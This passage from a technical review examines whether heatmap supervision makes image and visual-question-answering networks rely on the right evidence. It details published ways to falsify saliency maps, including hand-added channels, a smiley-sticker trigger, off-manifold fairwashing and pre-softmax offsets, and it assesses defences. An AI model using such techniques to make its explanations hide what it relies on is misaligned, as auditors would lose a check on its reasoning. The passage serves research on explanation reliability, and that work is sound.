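Fine-tuning might also have changed the network's reasoning, in which case the new map would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered with the Top-k penalty. They disturbed regions of 10,000 pictures step by step and tracked the predictions of the original and altered networks. When they disturbed regions in the order given by the original network's map, the two networks' predictions degraded almost identically. When they used the altered network's map, both degraded less than with a random order.

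The altered network apparently still used about the same regions, and its new map ranked regions worse than chance. Both networks had the same regions removed in the same order, which makes this comparison fairer than the one by Hundal and colleagues in *CAMAL*, where each network's own map set the order. It covers only one network and one penalty, and average curves can hide differences between individual pictures. Still, it is direct evidence that using gradient descent to change a network's map can leave the regions it uses nearly unchanged.

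### Any picture, on demand

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, got more exact control by editing a network by hand. They added a channel to the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and put the heatmap they wanted into it, with values far larger than those in the other channels. They then connected the new channel to the class scores so that the gradient with respect to it was also very large. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's values by its gradient, so the added channel dominates the heatmap.

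The connection must not change the scores, and Viering and colleagues arranged this in four ways:

1. The channel holds the same constant in every cell. Large weights carry it into the next layer, and a lower bias there subtracts exactly what it adds. The map is flat for every picture.
2. The channel holds a fixed image, in their case a smiley face, and the bias again cancels it.
3. A small random network computes the channel from the input, so the map varies from picture to picture. The channel feeds the scores through a sawtooth function, which never adds more than 0.01 but has a slope of 100 almost everywhere.
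4. The small network responds only to a smiley sticker. Without the sticker its output is zero and the original Grad-CAM map appears. With stickers in the picture, the map highlights them.

In the first two versions, Grad-CAM reports how much the score would change if the channel changed, but the channel never does.

Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592% before the edits and between 71.592% and 71.594% after them. Viering and colleagues attribute the differences in the first two versions to rounding. With three stickers on every picture, the original network and the fourth version both scored 69.048%.

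The fourth version is the most worrying because someone who inspects maps of ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong. Later attacks combine a trigger with a changed prediction. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes "red-herring" attacks, which use a false map to hide the changed prediction, from fully disguising attacks, in which the map looks the same as it did before the prediction changed.

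The edits are visible in the architecture. Viering and colleagues expected that an attacker could avoid this by using spare capacity in the existing weights, but they left this to future work. Heo's fine-tuned networks, whose architecture is unchanged, give that expectation some support.

### The four-cell network completed

The same trick produces a perfect score on a heatmap loss. In the four-cell network, a single channel $f$ responds to the shortcut at the bottom right, while the annotation marks the object at the top left. Now add two channels,

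$$g=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

with classifier weights of $+100$ and $-100$. The classifier averages each channel over the four cells, so $g$ adds $100\times 0.25=25$ to the score and $h$ subtracts 25. The score is still 0.5, and all of it still comes from the shortcut.

Each Grad-CAM weight is again the classifier's weight, up to a factor that rescaling removes. The map is then

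$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}100-25&-25\\-25&2-25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}75&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two channels cancel in the score, because the classifier averages over cells, but not in the map, where $g$ is in one cell and $h$ is spread over all four. The shortcut's value in the map falls from 2 to $-23$, which ReLU sets to 0. Scaled to its maximum, the resulting map equals the annotation, so the heatmap loss is exactly 0.

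This works for any picture, as long as every cell of $h$ contains the spatial mean of $g$. The two channels then contribute $100\,\bar g-100\,\bar g=0$ to the score. If $g$ marks the object, the map is positive on the object and zero elsewhere, provided the weights are large enough to push the shortcut below zero ($\pm 8$ is enough in the example). Such a network can locate the object, but its class score does not depend on the object. Blanking the top left changes both channels together and leaves the score at 0.5, whereas blanking the bottom right reduces it to 0.

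Grad-CAM fails here because it weights $g$ and $h$ separately, even though neither can change without the other. An input gradient avoids this problem because the altered network gives the same score as the original for every possible picture, so the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels is also the same.

### Input gradients are no refuge

A network altered to falsify its input gradient must give different outputs from the original on some inputs, but these can be inputs that never occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. A third feature, the applicant's taxes, is always 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is therefore zero for every real applicant, so adding a thousand times that quantity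 to the score changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for taxes, so gender appears to have almost no influence when judged by the gradient.

The same is true of photographs if, as is commonly assumed, they fill only a thin, curved slice of the space of all pixel combinations. Training fixes the classifier along the slice but not its slope in other directions. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients, there is another that gives identical outputs on the data but has a gradient map matching almost any chosen target. The mean squared error between the map and the target is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the slice and $D$ is the number of input values.

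Researchers fine-tuned networks on small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects until their heatmaps showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network showed the number under plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so agreement among related gradient methods offers little protection against this manipulation. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) similarly modified trained models to hide the models' use of a sensitive feature from many popular explanation methods at once.

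An even simpler method works for maps computed from scores before softmax, as Grad-CAM maps usually are. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this amount can be any function of the picture, so one can change the gradients of the scores at will. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such an addition to VGG19 without any training. They summed the top-left cell over all channels of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM then highlighted the top-left corner, whether it was used to locate a football or a dog. Maps computed after softmax did not change.

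### What a trained map is worth as evidence

A low heatmap loss therefore does not prove that a network has learned to use the marked region, because a network that relies entirely on the shortcut can also reach a loss of zero.

Training on the map also removes its value as an independent check. Without such training, a map that highlights the boat is informative, because there is no particular reason for it to do so unless the network responds to boats. After training, the map will probably highlight the boat whether or not the network responds to boats. Getting a map that highlights the object in a held-out picture doesn't restore the check, since the false maps of Heo and colleagues also carried over to pictures outside the training set.

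A serious objection is that all these researchers wanted a false map. A frame around the picture contains little that identifies a street car, so a network trained towards it has to separate its map from its evidence or lose accuracy. A network trained towards an object mask can use the object as its evidence. In the four-cell example, this takes one channel, while the false solution takes three, two of them in exact balance. The task loss does not reward that balance. If a network develops $g$ to highlight the object in its map, $g$ also adds object evidence to the score unless something cancels it. In Li and colleagues' boat example, training with masks apparently did change which evidence the network used. Viering and colleagues themselves write that Grad-CAM "is not 'broken'" for normally trained models.

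These constructions therefore show that misleading maps are possible, but give little evidence about how often they occur. A map can mislead even without exact balance. If $g$ has a weight of 12 and $h$ a weight of $-8$, the score is $0.5+3-2=1.5$, and a third of it comes from the shortcut. Before ReLU, the map is 10 at the top left and zero or less everywhere else, and its loss is again 0. This network does use the object, but much less exclusively than its map suggests. The heatmap loss can push training toward such a network, because a spread-out negative channel is one way to remove the shortcut from the map.

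Viering and colleagues also thought it hard to rule out that regular training could accidentally make Grad-CAM fail. Lerma and Lucas make a similar point about their altered network. It has the same training loss as the original, and no error signal reaches the added connection, so further training on the labels would not remove that connection.

Evidence from networks trained without intent to deceive is mixed. Dembinsky and colleagues found that heatmap losses can reduce reliance on some kinds of shortcut but not others, and that the losses that improved behaviour most were not necessarily the ones that improved the maps most. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examines penalties on shortcuts more broadly. The penalties gave limited help when the shortcut was correlated with concepts the modeller didn't know about. When it was correlated only with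 known concepts, they were effective in linear models but not in neural networks.

### Newer attacks and defences

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printouts and textured contact lenses. Half of the networks learned with maps of what people had marked as relevant, and the other half with a meaningless map that marked 28 of 49 cells around the border. Over five runs each, the first group scored 0.9723 on average and the second 0.9766, which suggests that a network can learn to show a meaningless heatmap without performing worse.

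This amounts to a control with wrong annotations, and in that test the human maps gave no advantage over the wrong ones. But the test included no shifted pictures. It also left out networks trained without any map, so both kinds of map may have helped, or neither may have.

As a defence, Piland and colleagues propose DiffGradCAM, which differentiates the class score minus the average score of the other classes, where Grad-CAM differentiates the class score alone. The subtraction removes anything added equally to every class score. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch towards border maps and measured the mean squared change in each kind of map. For ResNet-50 the change was 0.232 with Grad-CAM and 0.057 with DiffGradCAM, and for Inception-v3 it was 0.255 and 0.040. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, DiffGradCAM was no better (0.111 and 0.115).

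DiffGradCAM would stop the corner trick of Lerma and Lucas. It would not expose the four-cell network if $g$ and $h$ fed the score of only one class, because the cancelling pair would remain in the difference between scores and the map would still be false. The experiments also don't include an attacker who trains directly on the DiffGradCAM map.

Other defences require heavy computation or address a different threat. Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the directions in which real data vary, which removes most of the manipulation. Estimating those directions for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 took 48 hours on four graphics processors. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, is harder to falsify. Heo and colleagues could make SmoothGrad's maps look convincingly wrong only by losing about 10% in top-5 accuracy.

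*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing to make heatmaps more stable when the input is noisy. This does not address a developer who deliberately trains a network to display a false heatmap. Heo and colleagues moved Grad-CAM maps to the image border even in an adversarially trained ResNet50.

The attacks have spread to other kinds of model. *Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulates image classifiers that are supposed to be interpretable by design. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) alters the input rather than the network to steer the heatmaps of CLIP-based models without changing their predictions.

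Piland and colleagues left out tests that delete or restore pixels because, they argued, such tests measure a map's sensitivity to changed pixels and not its vulnerability to manipulation. That is reasonable for ranking heatmap methods by stability. Deletion is still the better way to find out what a network uses, provided that the experimenter chooses the regions instead of taking them from the trained map.

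## Question answering: human attention maps against random ones

Whereas Heo and colleagues deliberately moved heatmaps away from the evidence, researchers in visual question answering tried to move them onto it. In this task, a network receives a photograph and a written question about it, such as "What color is the bus?", and picks an answer from a fixed list, often of a thousand or more. In 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR trained networks to be sensitive to the regions that people had marked as relevant. They raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on a test meant to penalise guessing from the question. A year later, another group checked whether the human annotations were responsible for the gain and found that random regions worked just as well.

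### Guessing from the question

Both methods start from the same network, UpDn. An object detector proposes up to 36 regions in the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers, its region features. The network encodes the question and uses it to compute an attention weight for each region. It then uses these weights to average the region features, and its last layers combine the average with the question to score every candidate answer. Because the last layers receive the question directly, they can often answer without using the picture.

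Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give an example of a shortcut in the wording of questions: about 40% of those that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". No mask on the image can cover this shortcut, so a heatmap loss can only counter it indirectly, by giving the relevant regions more influence on the answer.

Ordinary test sets have the same answer frequencies as the training set, so a model can raise its score by guessing from those frequencies. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a split called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", in which the training and test frequencies differ. They pooled the questions of an existing dataset, grouped them by their first few words and their correct answer, and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. If the "What color is the"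 questions with the answer "white" go into the training set, no test question of that type has "white" as its answer. Version 2 of the split, which all the VQA-CP results below use, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Nearly all the content words in the test questions also occur in training, and both sets contain the same kinds of photograph.

A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.06% on the ordinary split and 8.76% on VQA-CP. The second figure would be zero if the people who supplied the answers had always agreed. Trained networks also did much worse on VQA-CP. MCB, which won a 2016 competition on this task, fell from 59.71% to 36.33%.

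### Maps made by deblurring

Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected the human annotations for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). They showed online workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. The workers sharpened parts of the picture by rubbing them with the mouse, and had to reveal as little as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. In an earlier version, the workers didn't see the answer and tended to stop too soon. For example, someone who had uncovered only two of three players would answer "two".

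To check the maps, Das and colleagues asked other people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals, so the marked regions usually contain enough to answer the question. Other regions might also be enough, and workers differed in what they marked. Maps that different workers made for the same question had an average rank correlation of 0.623, where 1 means the same ordering of locations and 0 means no relation. A map that marks the centre of every picture reached 0.458 against the human maps, so a network could match them fairly well without understanding the question.

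Das and colleagues collected almost 60,000 maps. HINT used 40,554 of these image-question pairs, about 6% of the data.

### Ranking the regions

HINT stands for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, use it to fine-tune a trained network until its ordering of the regions agrees with the human one. For region $k$, let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average value of the human map inside the region's box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. The human importance of the region is

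$$s_k=\frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}}.$$

The network's own importance score comes from gradients. Write $o$ for the score of the correct answer and $P_{k,i}$ for feature $i$ of the region. Then

$$\alpha_k=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial P_{k,i}}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues derive this measure from Grad-CAM, but it is a region-level input gradient, since it neither multiplies by the features nor drops negative values. It measures how fast the answer's score would rise if all the region's features rose together by the same small amount. This is a rather crude measure of importance, because features that push the score up can cancel those that push it down, so a region with a large effect on the answer can get an importance near zero.

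The human scores lie between 0 and 1, while the gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HINT}}=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

The set $S$ contains every pair in which the human map ranks region $r$ above $r'$ but the network ranks them in the opposite order. The coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss and was set to 10 for question answering. Like other losses on gradients, HINT requires differentiating twice.

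Suppose the question is about the colour of a bus, and the picture has three regions: the bus, the road and a tree. Their human scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their network scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The network wrongly ranks the road above the bus, which adds $0.6-0.2=0.4$ to the ranking loss, and the tree above the bus, which adds $0.4-0.2=0.2$. It ranks the road and the tree correctly, which adds nothing, so the total loss is $0.4+0.2=0.6$. Gradient descent raises the bus's score and lowers the other two until the order is right.

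As with GradMask, a blank map satisfies the ranking loss. The loss is zero whenever all three network scores are equal, as in a network that ignores the picture.

### Gradients instead of attention weights

Selvaraju and colleagues tested a baseline called attention alignment, which applies the same ranking loss to the attention weights that UpDn already computes for each region. It scored 39.37% on VQA-CP, no better than plain UpDn at 39.49%, while HINT scored 46.73%.

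Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the failure to the position of the attention weights in the network. A loss on the weights trains only the layers that compute them, so the later layers can still produce the answer from the question even when the weights match the human map. The gradient of the answer's score depends on all the layers. They also masked the regions one at a time and recorded how much the predicted answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients. The gradients were therefore the more faithful heatmap, though 0.48 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

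The results by question type suggest a different reading of the comparison:

| Accuracy on VQA-CP | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UpDn | 39.49% | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% |
| Attention alignment | 39.37% | 43.02% | 11.89% | 45.00% |
| HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% |

Attention alignment gained 2 points on the open-ended "Other" questions, and HINT gained 3. Almost all of HINT's advantage came from yes/no questions. If HINT had taught the network to look at the right objects, accuracy on counting questions would probably have risen too, but it fell slightly.

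The maps did move towards the human ones, with the rank correlation between network and human importance rising from -0.09 to 0.18 for a network trained on the ordinary split. People also preferred the new maps in two studies, though both measured only plausibility. In the main trust study, which used image captioning networks and not question answering, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for the same caption, one from a plain network and one from a HINT-trained network, and asked which network seemed more reasonable. Of 1,000 responses, 49.9% favoured HINT and 33.1% the plain network. In a smaller study with attention maps from question answering, the figures were 31% and 16.5%.

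### Criticising the wrong answers

Wu and Mooney's method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), addresses a gap in HINT. Asked what a man is eating, a network may connect the banana in the picture with the correct answer, "banana", and still answer "hot dog" because that answer is more common in training. Its map for "banana" highlights the right object, but that object may contribute even more to "hot dog".

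SCR selects a small set of regions that probably matter. One loss requires at least one of them to influence the correct answer at least as much as any region outside the set. Another loss takes up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one and makes them less sensitive to the most influential region. SCR scored 49.17% on VQA-CP with human deblurring maps and 49.45% with people's written explanations of their answers.

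Wu and Mooney also ran SCR without human explanations, choosing regions whose labels matched nouns in the question or the answer. These sets contained a little over half of the regions that the human explanations selected, but SCR still reached 48.47%. In hindsight, this suggested that the content of the annotations had little effect.

### Random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the scrambled-annotation control on HINT and SCR. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn network with four different sets of importance scores. The first set was the human scores. The second replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, so that the loss favoured the regions people had considered irrelevant. The other two were random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. HINT used the deblurring maps and SCR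 used the written explanations. The table gives averages over five runs on VQA-CP.

| Extra loss and annotation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Yes/no (test) | Other (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
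| HINT, new random each epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 67.1% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| SCR, new random each epoch | 69.6% | 49.2% | 74.7% | 45.1% |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human maps and 8.0 with random ones. The gain remained even when the "relevant" regions changed every epoch, so the network had no consistent regions to learn.

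Shrestha and colleagues tested the differences by drawing 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of test questions and comparing average accuracy with Welch's t-test. Within each method, no comparison between annotations gave a p-value below 0.3, while every comparison with the plain network gave a p-value of essentially zero. High p-values don't prove that the annotations work equally well, but overall accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between them, compared with a gain of 8 or 9 points over the plain network. Networks trained with different annotations also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human maps matched its inverted and random versions on 90% to 92% of test questions, but matched the plain network on only 84%.

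SCR with human explanations and SCR with random regions had equal overall accuracy but differed by question type. The human version scored 48.0% on open-ended questions and the random version 45.1%, while the random version did better on yes/no questions. The t-tests compared overall accuracy, so they couldn't detect this difference. The content of the explanations may well have mattered on open-ended questions, but 48.0% is only 0.8 points above the plain network, so most of the gap comes from random regions lowering accuracy.

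A later result from Piland and colleagues fits the same pattern. Their iris networks did no better with human maps than with a meaningless border.

### Why forgetting answer frequencies pays

Shrestha and colleagues start their explanation with training accuracy, which fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. They argue that the extra loss disturbs what the network has learned, including the answer frequencies, and that this helps on VQA-CP.

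The yes/no questions show the effect clearly. "No" is the more common answer in the training set, but "yes" is more common in the test set. Suppose 80% of the training answers are "no" and 80% of the test answers are "yes" (invented figures). A network that always answers "no" gets 20% of the test questions right. A network that no longer favors the more common training answer and guesses at random gets 50%, a gain of 30 points, although it has learned nothing about the pictures. A network that always answers "yes" gets 80%.

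In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed how far one can take this. The group includes all three researchers from the random-map study. They drew answers at random with the training frequencies inverted, using only the first few words of the question and not the picture. This scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than any published method they compared. In another experiment, they blocked a trained network's top-scoring answer, and its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%. On held-out questions whose answers followed the training frequencies, the same change cut overall accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%.

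If forgetting is what helps, a loss without any heatmap should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the network's score for every answer towards zero, right or wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(P,\mathbf{0}).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task; $P$ is the list of predicted scores between 0 and 1; and $A$ is the list of correct scores. The model scored 48.9% on the test set when this penalty was applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% when it was applied to all of them. Both versions scored about 48% on open-ended questions, matching SCR with human explanations.

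The gradient of such a blunt penalty may explain why it could weaken the network's preference for frequent answers. The network computes each score $p$ by squashing a raw value into the range from 0 to 1, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to that raw value is $\lambda p$. The penalty therefore pushes down hardest on the answers with the highest scores, which are the frequent ones if the network guesses from the question. At the exact minimum of the combined loss, every score would be $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its value without the penalty and the winning answer would stay the same, so the benefit presumably arises before training has settled.

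Random maps may act similarly through HINT's ranking loss. When a random order replaces the human one, the network ranks each pair of regions wrongly half the time. In the bus example, the three differences between network scores add up to $0.4+0.2+0.2=0.8$, so the average loss over all possible orders is 0.4. If the order keeps changing, the only dependable way to reduce the average loss is to make the network's scores more alike. This restricts the network without favouring any region. Neither study tested whether this happened.

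Teney and colleagues also point out that the questions with human maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set than the full training set does, so fine-tuning on them could help whatever map is used. This may have contributed to HINT's gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the zero-score penalty worked on a random 1% of the training questions.

On the ordinary split, the answer frequencies do not change between training and testing, so forgetting them should lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3% after fine-tuning with HINT and human maps, and to between 59.4% and 60.3% with inverted or random maps. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small improvement on this split, from 62.85% to 63.38%, but they kept the ordinary loss on all the training questions, including those without a map. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on the questions with maps,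 as both methods do for VQA-CP.

### What the human maps did change

The human maps had some effect. In Shrestha and colleagues' runs on VQA-CP, the rank correlation between HINT's importance scores and the human ones was 0.102 after training on human maps, up from 0.011 for the plain network. It was 0.051 to 0.057 with random maps and about zero with inverted maps. With SCR, training on inverted scores unexpectedly produced a higher correlation (0.058) than training on the human ones (0.034).

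Shrestha and colleagues also counted how many correct answers were improperly grounded, meaning that the region most important to the network was not among the three most relevant according to people. The share was 70.24% for HINT with human maps and 80.22% for SCR with human explanations, both lower than with inverted or random annotations. If the top region were picked at random from 36, the share would be about 92%. HINT's networks therefore ranked a relevant region first more often than chance, but still not for most of their correct answers.

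All these figures are based on gradients, which HINT optimises directly. They show that the map moved a little towards the human one, but not whether the network used the marked regions more than before. The gain in accuracy did not depend on the network using those regions more.

Accuracy on VQA-CP may be a poor way to detect better grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured whether plain UpDn's answers rely on the relevant objects. Of the VQA-CP questions they could check, the network answered 36% correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. A network can therefore do well on this split without using the relevant regions, and one that starts to use them might not score higher. The results with random maps refute the claim that human maps caused HINT's gain, but they don't show that supervision with human maps can never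 help.

### When the relevant object is missing

One reason it might have failed to help is that the network often never received the relevant object. If the detector labels a bus as a truck, for example, a loss can hardly teach the network to rely on the bus. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined GQA, a dataset whose questions come with exact pointers to the objects they concern. The detector had captured everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. Matching annotations to regions by position, as HINT and SCR do, marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them contained the right object.

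Reich and Schultz replaced the usual region features with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, which let them correct wrong objects and add missing ones in the training data. They tested on questions with changed answer frequencies, using only those for which the detector had found every relevant object. Accuracy was 62.5% without any extra loss, 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with SCR and 66.2% with attention alignment, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues had rejected. Without the corrections, none of the three methods improved on the plain network by more than 0.2 points.

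The content of the annotations mattered in this setting. Attention alignment scored 2.2 points higher, and HINT 0.7 points higher, when the annotations marked regions with the right object than when they marked regions in the right place. This compares good annotations with mediocre ones, so it is a milder test than random maps. The benefit also did not carry over reliably. With LXMERT, a transformer network, HINT made grounding considerably worse even after the corrections, and Reich and Schultz found no consistent improvement from any method on questions with deblurring maps. The largest gain on GQA, to 68.8%, came from VisFIS, a later method that does pass the scrambled-annotation control.

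## Question answering: training on what happens when regions are removed

HINT trains a network only on the ranking of its gradients. VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) also removes regions from the picture during training and penalises the network based on how it answers from the remaining regions. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tested the method on three datasets whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. It raised accuracy on all three with human annotations but not with random ones.

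### Four extra losses

VisFIS trains the same UpDn network as HINT and SCR. Write $x$ for the region features, $e$ for the human importance scores, $x_e$ for the picture with only the marked regions left and $x_u$ for the picture with only the unmarked ones. A region counts as marked if its score exceeds a threshold. To remove a region, Ying and colleagues set all its features to $-1$, which gave the best average validation accuracy of five replacements they tried. With $f$ for the network's answer probabilities, $y$ for the correct answer and $g$ for the network's own importance scores, the loss is

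$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(f(x_e),y)+\lambda_2\,\text{KL}(U\,\|\,f(x_u))+\lambda_3\lVert g_u\rVert_1-\lambda_4\cos(e,g).$$

CE is cross-entropy, $U$ gives every answer the same probability, KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and $g_u$ is the part of $g$ that belongs to unmarked regions.

For example, the question might be what colour the bus is, in a picture of a bus, a road and a tree where only the bus is marked. The sufficiency term (weight $\lambda_1$) removes the road and the tree and trains the network to give the right colour from the bus alone. The uncertainty term ($\lambda_2$) removes the bus and trains the network to treat all answers as equally likely. The invariance term ($\lambda_3$) pushes the gradients of the road and the tree towards zero. The alignment term ($\lambda_4$) rewards agreement between the human and network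 scores, measured by cosine similarity. Human scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and network scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 have a cosine similarity of 0.67. It is 1 when the two lists are proportional.

The sufficiency and uncertainty terms constrain the network's behaviour, specifically its answers to altered pictures. The uncertainty term also penalises shortcuts based on the question's wording, because a network that guesses "tennis" from the words "what sport" will still do so when the relevant regions are removed. The invariance and alignment terms constrain the explanation through heatmap losses on an input gradient, so a network could in principle satisfy them with a heatmap that misrepresents what it relies on.

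A network can also satisfy the behavioural terms without learning to use the visual evidence. A block of $-1$s never occurs in an intact picture, so the network can learn to become uncertain when it detects one and otherwise keep guessing the answer from the question.

### Accuracy with human and random annotations

Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the objects each question is about. They also used a sample of about 101,000 training questions from GQA, and VQA-HAT, which has the human deblurring maps. They grouped questions by their first few words and split each group 80/20. They chose all settings by accuracy on questions with the same frequencies as the training data, so they did not tune the method to the shifted test.

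The table gives UpDn's accuracy on ordinary test questions, then on shifted ones. For VQA-HAT, it covers only open-ended questions, so it leaves out the yes/no questions that accounted for most of HINT's original gain.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 71.37 / 36.80 | 51.82 / 31.80 | 37.53 / 28.76 |
| Random regions removed, no annotations | 71.72 / 39.08 | 51.59 / 31.65 | 37.99 / 29.34 |
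| HINT-style loss | 71.32 / 37.96 | 51.38 / 31.99 | 36.93 / 27.38 |
| SCR-style loss | 71.48 / 37.31 | 51.54 / 31.61 | 37.24 / 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 / 43.78 | 54.81 / 34.88 | 38.75 / 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70 / 33.28 | 49.82 / 29.93 | 37.16 / 27.51 |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat the best method that uses no annotations by 4.7 points on the shifted test. The HINT-style loss did not significantly beat that method on any of the three datasets. On VQA-HAT, even with yes/no questions included, the HINT-style loss lowered accuracy on the shifted test from 38.95% to 37.95%, while VisFIS raised it to 40.49%.

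Accuracy on ordinary questions also rose, so forgetting the answer frequencies cannot easily explain the gain. Shrestha and colleagues had recommended a similar check in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), a version of the random-map study. They argued that a network with real grounding should do well on the shifted test without a large drop in training accuracy. They also called for synthetic datasets in which the relevant objects are known for every question, as in CLEVR-XAI.

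VisFIS performed worse than the plain network when trained with random annotations, so the extra losses don't help regardless of which regions are marked. But some of the drop is expected, because the sufficiency term then trains the model to give the right answer from regions that often don't contain the evidence for it. Removing random regions without treating them as relevant is a fairer comparison, and VisFIS with human annotations outperformed that too.

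The size of the gain is less certain. Ying and colleagues made three more random splits of CLEVR-XAI, and VisFIS raised shifted accuracy over the plain network by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 on the original split. With LXMERT, VisFIS raised accuracy on the original split from 73.76% to 74.83%, and the HINT-style loss raised it to 74.56%.

### What each term contributes

Ying and colleagues also trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with the terms separately and in combination. Besides accuracy, the table shows how often the network answered correctly given only the marked regions, and its average confidence given only the unmarked ones (lower is better). It also shows how plausible the maps were, measured as their rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

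| Added terms | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy, marked regions only | Confidence, unmarked regions only | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.80 | 48.82 | 55.17 | 28.82 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 45.31 | 71.41 | 28.60 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 10.75 | 4.16 | 8.56 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 61.19 | 64.22 | 37.20 |
| Random removal, no annotations | 39.08 | 73.59 | 60.93 | 17.32 |
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 76.94 | 81.42 | 16.27 |
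| Sufficiency + alignment | 41.63 | 78.55 | 80.02 | 35.73 |
| Sufficiency + uncertainty | 41.54 | 77.83 | 41.68 | 23.41 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78 | 76.65 | 43.64 | 22.67 |

Alignment alone gained 4.81 points, more than any other single term. A heatmap loss can thus improve accuracy under shift, but the choice of heatmap seems to matter. Ying and colleagues computed the map with Expected Gradients when they used alignment alone. This method takes gradients at points between the picture and another training picture and multiplies them by the difference between the two. Alignment with these maps scored 71.80% on validation questions, compared with 71.03% with plain gradients. The HINT-style loss, which compared only the order of plain gradients, gained 1.16 points on the shifted test.

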